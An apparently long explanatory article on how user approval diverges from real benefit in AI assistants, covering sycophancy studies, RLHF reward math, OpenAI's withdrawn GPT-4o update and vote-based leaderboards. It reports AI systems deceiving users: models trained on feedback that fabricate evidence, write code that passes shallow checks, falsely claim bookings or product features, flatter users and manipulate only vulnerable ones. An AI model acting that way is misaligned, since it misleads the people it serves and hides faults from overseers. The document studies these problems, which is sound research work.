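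"AI slows developers down" is out of date as a general claim about current tools. METR measured a slowdown in a small group of expert developers using the tools of early 2025. Its later estimates suggest a speedup, even though the keenest users and the most suitable tasks were missing from the data.

### How well developers can judge their own speed

Felt speed can be a poor gauge of measured speed whether AI makes people slower or faster. But there is little direct evidence for this. METR knows of only one field experiment that compared felt and measured speed in the same developers, its own trial with 16 people. In its update on the second experiment, METR mentions that some developers reported very high speedups, but gives no average to compare with the measured times.

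*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports a controlled laboratory trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which participants made the opposite error and underestimated how much the tool had raised their productivity. Researchers therefore can't correct felt speed by subtracting a standard amount.

A research review gives broader but weaker support. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants, 27 of which set out to measure productivity. In those 27, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 6.7% were negative. Of the results based on objective measures, 54.5% were positive and 14.3% were negative. The two kinds of result often come from different studies and concern different aspects of productivity, so the gap doesn't show that individual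 developers misjudged their own productivity.

Questionnaire wording may explain part of the gap. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that nothing changed or that she got slower. Researchers who use such statements can therefore miss a slowdown even if developers notice it.

Wittig and colleagues also found that developers often criticise tools they believe make them more productive. Five of the eight results about tool quality were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. This is a small count, but it suggests that developers' reports of speed don't simply reflect a liking for the tool.

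Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80), which was enough to make a slowdown look like a speedup. An error that large matters less when the real effect is large. If the survey respondents who reported a threefold gain were wrong by the same factor, AI would still have doubled their speed. No evidence shows that the factor stays the same for other people and tools, but a developer who says AI cut a 20-hour job to two hours is more likely to be right than one who says it saved her ten minutes in an hour.

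### Refusing to work without AI

A developer who turns down paid work because she would have to do it without AI gives up money, so her refusal is stronger evidence that she values AI than a thumbs-up would be. But it is still a form of user approval, because it depends on what she believes AI does for her.

Such a refusal can't establish that AI makes people faster, because people can want to keep a tool that doesn't save them time. In the first trial, AI slowed the developers down on average, though some may have been faster with it. After the trial ended, 69% kept using Cursor, and one said they were unlikely to join another such study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

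The developers may have had reasons other than speed to keep using Cursor. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many did so only because they had misjudged how fast they were working. If AI makes tedious work less tiring, it benefits the developer even when the work takes longer. She may accept that trade on a project she maintains in her spare time, but an employer paying for the extra hours may not.

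Refusal can also reflect habit. A participant in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If a developer's skills have faded, AI may save her a lot of time compared with working alone, but some of that saving only makes up for the ability she lost. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility in their first paper but did not test it.

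Withholding particular tasks is more informative than refusing to take part, because it shows which tasks the developer expects AI to help with most. She may be right, especially when she expects AI to save many hours. The first trial showed that developers can tell long tasks from short ones, but it did not show that they can tell which tasks AI will shorten.

In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI access for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and some respondents named sums larger than their entire pay. The question was also hypothetical, and employees' answers may leave out much of the benefit, since employers gain most directly from faster work.

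## Agreeable assistants and training on user approval

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. For example, someone who asks an assistant whether she was unfair to her sister will probably like the answer if the assistant takes her side, whether or not she was unfair. She can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code, and she can't check it against her own view of the quarrel, because that view is what she wanted checked. Users tend to approve of sycophancy, and developers train assistants partly on user approval, so training can make it worse.

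### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 11 AI models with answers from people. Among answers that took a clear position, it measured the share that endorsed what the user had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher.

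They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three numbers, which would make it a difference in percentage points. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the rates are for models that companies have since replaced.

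The human answers came from strangers on Reddit and from advice columnists. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers have to compare an assistant with whatever it replaces to judge the harm it does. If it replaces a talk with a best friend, the friend may be just as partial. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) add in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the baseline for the Reddit posts, but those workers were also strangers.

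### What agreement does to users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

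| Effect of endorsement, in points | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

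The endorsing replies therefore earned more approval while making people less willing to apologise or change. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

These experiments had no neutral version, because people often took a neutral reply as agreement. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people enjoyed the endorsement or that they resented being told off. It is also unclear how much harm the endorsement did in the live chats. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. The disapproving assistant condemned every user, including any who had behaved well, so some of the apologies it encouraged may have been unnecessary.

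In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person, although an AI had written every reply. People rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but were no more influenced by them. A low opinion of AI advice may therefore give users little protection against it. Users also did not reliably recognise flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people called the endorsing assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

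### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared three versions of GPT-4o in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One was agreeable, one challenged the user, and one was neutral, with validating language removed in a second step. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to all three without knowing which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the agreeable version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

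People who chose the agreeable assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The people who chose the agreeable version don't seem to have been fooled, since they said they chose it because it was pleasant. But a company that sees only the votes may conclude that the agreeable assistant gives better advice.

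In a separate study of 391 people, the agreeable version scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (an effect size of 0.54) and on making people feel validated (0.73). The difference on practical information and new perspectives was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, mostly about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the agreeable version found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and felt increasingly understood. They did not become more open to being wrong, and their mood was no better. The agreeable version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, according to an analysis of the conversations.

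By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, though they spent just as much time with other people. That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it is weaker evidence than the 500 choices. It is also still self-reported.

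### Approval and measured behaviour

Maier and colleagues asked each person to choose how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People chose after a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, after a chat with another participant, or without advice. The researchers paid out the prize as the winner had chosen.

People rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones, with similar gaps for how rational and convincing they seemed. They also rated the AI advisers 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. This matched the transcripts, in which 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. But average donations hardly differed, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

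The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. People may have trusted the AI because it made more effort and told them more about the charity. Even so, the AI's advantage of nearly one standard deviation in approval came with no detectable change in what people did.

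When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. But when it advised users, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating each user's own view. A developer who only asked the model how it would divide the money itself would have badly misjudged the advice it gives users.

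An assistant's other effects can also outweigh its agreement with users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary assistant was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's initial leaning, yet people with opposite leanings still made more similar choices. When the researchers made the assistant more sycophantic, raising the gap to 58.7 points, it pushed them towards different choices. A mildly one-sided assistant may still tell people enough about the other side to bring their choices closer together.

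The clearest evidence of worse outcomes comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), in which novices used an assistant to help fix faulty machine-learning programs, a task with a right answer. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and encouraged them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, so they would have been unlikely to correct for it in a rating.

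### How approval becomes behaviour

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They then fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, according to OpenAI's description of its own method (quoted in Willison, 2025). Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and gradually becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. People can't score millions of answers by hand, so a reward model scores them.

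Developers usually train the reward model on a large set of side-by-side votes. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to assign high probabilities to the choices people made, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

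Turning the formula round gives the score difference that matches an observed preference:

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. Agreement then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to an answer's reward score. If people also choose the correct one of two equally agreeable answers 60% of the time, because errors are hard to spot, correctness adds 0.41 points too. If the two effects add, a reward model trained on which answers people chose, but not why, gives the same score to an answer that is wrong but agreeable and one that is right but unwelcome.

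Next, developers train the assistant to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because a model that chases the score alone can drift into strange text. If an assistant has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives A with probability *q*, the new probability *p* should maximise

*p r*_A + (1 − *p*) *r*_B − β[*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

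The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets measures how far the assistant has moved (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of answer A by a factor that depends on the score difference and the penalty. If the reward model matches people's choices exactly, that factor is (P/(1 − P))^(1/β).

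If people prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time and β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. An assistant that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would agree 60% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and other rewards can discourage agreement, so 98% is not a forecast. The calculation shows how a mild preference among users can lead an assistant to agree almost every time.

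A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't compare two answers, so the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't apply directly. Developers can instead train a model to predict whether a user will click thumbs-up and use that prediction as part of the score.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

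One of OpenAI's changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's reasoning that this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The company concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When developers combine several rewards, adding one reduces the relative influence of the rest. OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated their effects, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy but haven't been shown to be its only cause.

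OpenAI had checked the update before release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, lists tests of ability, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts, and the company's usual small trials, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage. The tests generally looked good, and users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it.

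OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few expert testers had vague doubts about it. A commentary reproduced in ISPR's *Perils of presence* criticises the company for putting general users' enthusiasm ahead of those doubts. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down. A more serious problem is that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to decide whether it was good enough to release. A model trained to get thumbs-ups is likely to get them in a trial, so the trial provided little independent evidence that the training had worked.

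OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to let users adjust the assistant's personality. Measuring satisfaction later can help when bad advice turns out badly within a few weeks and the user realises why. But long-term satisfaction is still user approval, and people in the three-week experiment rated the agreeable assistant as more helpful throughout. Letting users choose a personality doesn't solve the problem either if most choose the agreeable one.

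### Training that made errors more convincing

Researchers had demonstrated related problems in the laboratory before the GPT-4o episode. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training described above. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, then compared those judgements with the known solutions.

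After the training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead, some models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The people had little time and would have caught more errors with more time, but raters who produce training data and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are often in a hurry too.

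In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the assistant learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that inspected a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

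The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. They had designed the simulated users to be open to manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward it. It does show that an assistant's behaviour can look fine on average while a few users receive harmful answers.

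More recently, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Nature* that training language models to be warmer, which sounds harmless, can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is Anthropic's 2026 study of real users' conversations with its assistant Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's value judgements as her own, or hand over personal decisions and actions to it. They call this *disempowerment potential* because they usually can't tell from a transcript what the user went on to believe or do. The most common severe kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

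The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so a tendency to rate some subjects more generously than others, such as relationship advice over coding help, can't fully explain it.

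Ratings depended on whether users knew that something had gone wrong. The share of thumbs-ups was above average when a transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when it showed that a user had acted on the assistant's words against her own values. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and some of them wrote, "It wasn't me". They could see the damage, whereas someone newly convinced of a conspiracy theory thinks the assistant has shown her the truth.

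The ratings covered whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Users who got what they asked for may also have been right to approve, since deferring to someone else on a decision isn't always harmful.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model of the kind Anthropic trains would favour such answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit answers that disempower the user, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger selections. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share among its picks should have grown with the size of the selection, but the share barely changed. This reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, lacked the bias that users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't steer the assistant away from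 disempowering answers either.

### Reducing sycophancy

Developers can reduce sycophancy directly. Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that extra training on examples where the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer made models less likely to repeat users' mistakes. The neutral assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments is another example, though its two-step method only removed validating language and may not have improved the underlying advice.

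Some current models also resist pressure well in particular fields. Powdthavee (2026) tested seven leading models on twelve investment scenarios, some of them fraudulent, in 3,360 conversations. The models did not give fewer fraud warnings to investors who were already convinced, and may have given them slightly more. None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment, while human advisers did so 13% to 14% of the time. Under pressure, the advisers also held back warnings two to four times as often as the models. Fraud has well-known warning signs, which may make it easier for a model to hold its position there than in a quarrel between sisters.

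Reducing agreement with all users would be a mistake, because users are often right. Suppose that 70% of people who describe a quarrel behaved reasonably. One assistant agrees with 90% of those people and with 20% of the rest. Another agrees with 69% of users at random. Both agree 69% of the time overall, but the first judges the quarrel correctly in 87% of cases and the second in only 58%. Cheng and colleagues' test uses only Reddit posts by people whom readers had blamed. It therefore can't fully distinguish these assistants, and it would give a perfect score to one that condemned everyone.

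Agreement can also be kind, and someone who has just lost her job may want comfort before she wants an assessment of her mistakes. But comforting her doesn't require telling her she was right. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, a warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas what the reply said about their behaviour affected both. An assistant should therefore be able to sympathise with a user and still tell her that she owes her sister an apology. Since training for warmth can itself increase sycophancy, developers have to test for both warmth and sycophancy.

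## When ranking assistants by approval selects for help

Users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but they also like many useful assistants. A developer with several versions of an assistant therefore needs to know when the highest-rated one is likely to help users more or less than the others. The developer can work this out fairly precisely with a simple model of what goes into a rating.

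### Help, appeal and noise

Suppose a user's rating of an assistant has three parts:

rating = *h* + *a* + noise

Help (*h*) is how much the assistant improves the user's results, according to an outcome measure. Appeal (*a*) is anything else that affects its ratings among users in general, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Noise is anything specific to one user's rating, such as her mood, and averages zero.

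Averaging over many users removes the noise and leaves *h* + *a*, which is why collecting more ratings didn't make the more helpful assistant win in the earlier example. Suppose assistant A has *h* = 0.5 and *a* = 0, while assistant B has *h* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.6. A helps more, but B's average rating approaches 0.8 and A's approaches 0.5.

Ratings can still be a reasonable guide to help even when they reflect a lot of appeal. If appeal varies among assistants as much as help does, and the two are uncorrelated, the average rating has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with help. The higher-rated of two assistants is then the more helpful one 75% of the time. Nielsen and Levy found the same share for ordinary software, though the match may be a coincidence.

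### When choosing by rating backfires

Suppose a developer has a pool of versions and enough ratings to remove the noise, so that each version's average rating is *S* = *h* + *a*. If help and appeal follow a joint normal distribution, the expected help of a version with rating *S* is

E[*h* | *S*] = E[*h*] + (Cov(*h*, *S*) / Var(*S*)) × (*S* − E[*S*])

The covariance, Cov, is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Since *S* is *h* + *a*,

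Cov(*h*, *S*) = Var(*h*) + Cov(*h*, *a*)

The variance of *S* is always positive, so a higher rating predicts less help when

Cov(*h*, *a*) < −Var(*h*)

The condition is *ρ* < −*σ*_h/*σ*_a, where *σ*_h and *σ*_a are the standard deviations of help and appeal and *ρ* is the correlation between them. A correlation can't be below −1, so choosing by rating can backfire in this way only if appeal varies more than help. Appeal must also fall by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of help.

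If help has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 1.5, with a correlation of −0.8, their covariance is −1.2. The covariance of help and rating is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the variance of the ratings is 1 + 2.25 − 2.4 = 0.85. Dividing −0.2 by √0.85 gives a correlation of about −0.22 between rating and help. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-rated of ten versions therefore has an expected help of 1.54 × −0.22, or about a third of a standard deviation below average, so the developer would do better to pick a version at random.

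| Correlation of help and appeal | Correlation of rating and help | Expected help of the top-rated of ten, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | +0.85 |
| −0.5 | 0.19 | +0.29 |
| −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.22 | −0.33 |

Fewer ratings would reduce the expected loss in the last case. If only ten people rated each version and the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the loss would be 0.23 instead of 0.33, because the choice would be closer to random.

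These results assume that help and appeal add up, that everyone gets the same help from a given version, and that the noise cancels out. Without the normal distribution, the developer can still use the condition to tell whether help tends to fall as ratings rise, but the top-rated version may not follow that trend. The results also assume a fixed pool. Training on ratings can produce versions with more appeal than any in the original pool, and the correlation between help and appeal may be different among them.

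### Which assistants meet the condition

Ranking assistants by approval probably selects for help when the assistants differ widely in ability. GPT-3.5 helped programmers more than either CodeLlama model did, and it got higher ratings. Ratings are also more reliable when users can see the result, for example by running a program, because failures then count against the assistant.

The condition is more plausible for versions of one assistant that have nearly the same ability but differ in manner. Their help varies little, so their appeal can easily vary more. Taking the user's side in every quarrel makes a version more appealing but its advice worse. A homework assistant that supplies finished answers may please students more than one that asks them questions, but teach them less. An assistant that guesses confidently may get better ratings than one that admits it doesn't know, if users can't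 check the answer.

A developer can test the condition by measuring both help and ratings, but this takes many versions of the assistant. With ten versions, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the −0.22 in the example would normally go unnoticed. A correlation of that size would be significant only with about 80 versions.

### Leaderboards built on votes

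Public leaderboards rank AI models by approval. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request and get answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both, and they learn the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but they still see each answer's length, tone and layout. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula.

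Extra votes make Arena's leaderboard a more reliable record only of what voters prefer, and that preference includes appeal. Arena tells users in its *FAQ* that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". Close contests need many votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM could change the top-ranked model by removing 0.003% of the votes.

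Voters do reward accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Using an AI model to score each answer's accuracy, they estimated that accuracy affected votes more than length, formatting or tone did, though its importance varied widely between users. Their method assumes that a less accurate answer is never better, so it couldn't have shown that voters prefer errors, but it could have shown that accuracy hardly matters.

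*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating these leaderboards as a measure of how persuasive answers are to typical users. It is fairer to criticise them for testing typical requests instead of long, consequential work. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in doubting free votes, and it relied on its own judgement of which answer was better. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often voters are wrong.

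### Adjusting for length and style

Arena's operators introduced an adjustment called *style control* in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds the difference in style between two answers to the usual Bradley-Terry calculation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ* × style difference))

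Here *β* is a model's adjusted rating and *γ* is the estimated effect of style. The full version has separate terms for length, headings, bold phrases and lists. It measures each difference relative to the two answers' total, so 20 extra words matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520.

Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In April 2025 Arena also adjusted for emoji and tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and the adjustment lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Adjusting for loading time is debatable, since faster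 answers benefit the user.

Adjusting for length and layout has the same problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the adjustment discounts some of the answer's helpfulness along with its appeal.

If adjusting a ranking mainly removes the effect of appeal, the adjusted ranking should agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, checked this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, dropped 48. Yet among the 38 models with scores on both, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many ability tests, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Adjusting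 for formatting alone left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.70.

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208. But the correlation with benchmark progress was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

Neither result shows that style control is useless. Ability tests measure what a model can do alone, so style control could make a ranking better reflect how much models help people without improving its correlation with those tests. Better models may also write better-organised answers. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed can separate the two explanations, and recommend publishing both rankings.

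The correlations of about 0.7 make it unlikely that leaderboards covering a wide range of models meet the condition for harm, but they provide little evidence about comparisons between versions of a single model.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Companies can test several unreleased versions on Arena and release the one that does best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4.

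Some of the gain from this practice is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' simulations give larger gains for versions that differ, but the paper reports those gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

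Ranking by approval can also select for appeal. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This version fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji. Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena requests, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Part of the gain may be real skill at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has disputed some of their claims.

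Companies may still test several versions anonymously, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. These votes correct well for luck, because the score of a version that was only lucky will drop. But new voters will like a charming version as much as the first ones did, so fresh votes don't correct for appeal.

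### Asking again once the results are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings that users give after they know the result are better for training. Their assistant advised customers on products such as televisions. It could see every product's features and the customers couldn't, so they had to rely on what it told them.

The researchers scored each customer's outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Another AI model played the customers during training. When it judged the assistant straight after each conversation, satisfaction rose steadily over the course of training while the outcome score fell below zero. The assistant learned to make false claims, for example that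 a television had 8K resolution.

A second assistant learned from judgements that the simulated customer made after seeing what it had bought. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other.

| Average | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
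| Outcome score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two assistants almost the same. Afterwards, they strongly favoured the one that had told the truth. A single later question was therefore enough to distinguish a harmful assistant from a useful one, which immediate approval couldn't do.

Companies can't wait a year to learn how every purchase or contract turned out, so Liang and colleagues used an AI model to simulate the consequences. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't change the result by sounding optimistic, which removes its incentive to mislead the customer.

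The method can only account for results that people see. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lost any points. The experiment also gave everyone a clear requirement and revealed the answer within minutes. Someone who stops speaking to her sister on an assistant's advice may never find out what an apology would have achieved. The assistants were small, older models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the experiment still shows how training on early ratings can go wrong.

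### Learning from choices instead of opinions

Developers can also look at what users choose instead of what they say they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of imaginary emails to 50 people who handle email at work and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and how routine they were.

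Effort correlated most strongly with people's choices, at 0.60 across the 16 emails, while urgency showed no correlation. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. The researchers then used three sets of weights to predict the 750 choices. Weights based on what people said predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves 61.3%.

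Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong, because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally on average (2.06 and 2.18). The researchers also derived the third set of weights from the choices it was predicting, which gave it an advantage, yet it did only 3.6 percentage points better than people's own account. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a settings page to decide when an assistant should offer help.

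The study doesn't show which emails people should hand over, because nobody in it received a draft and so there was no outcome to measure. A choice shows what someone wants, which depends partly on what appeals to them. People who prefer help with demanding emails may save themselves a lot of work, or may hand over the replies that need their own judgement. Inferring preferences from choices corrects people's mistaken accounts of what they like, but it doesn't show whether what they like helps them.

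### The case for approval

Users often know things about their goals that a tester doesn't. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a system that sends each request to ten AI models and shows the answer that best suits the user. They predicted that it would win 65% of votes against the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it had information about the user's tastes, and 54% if it had only the request. The models it chose had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini.

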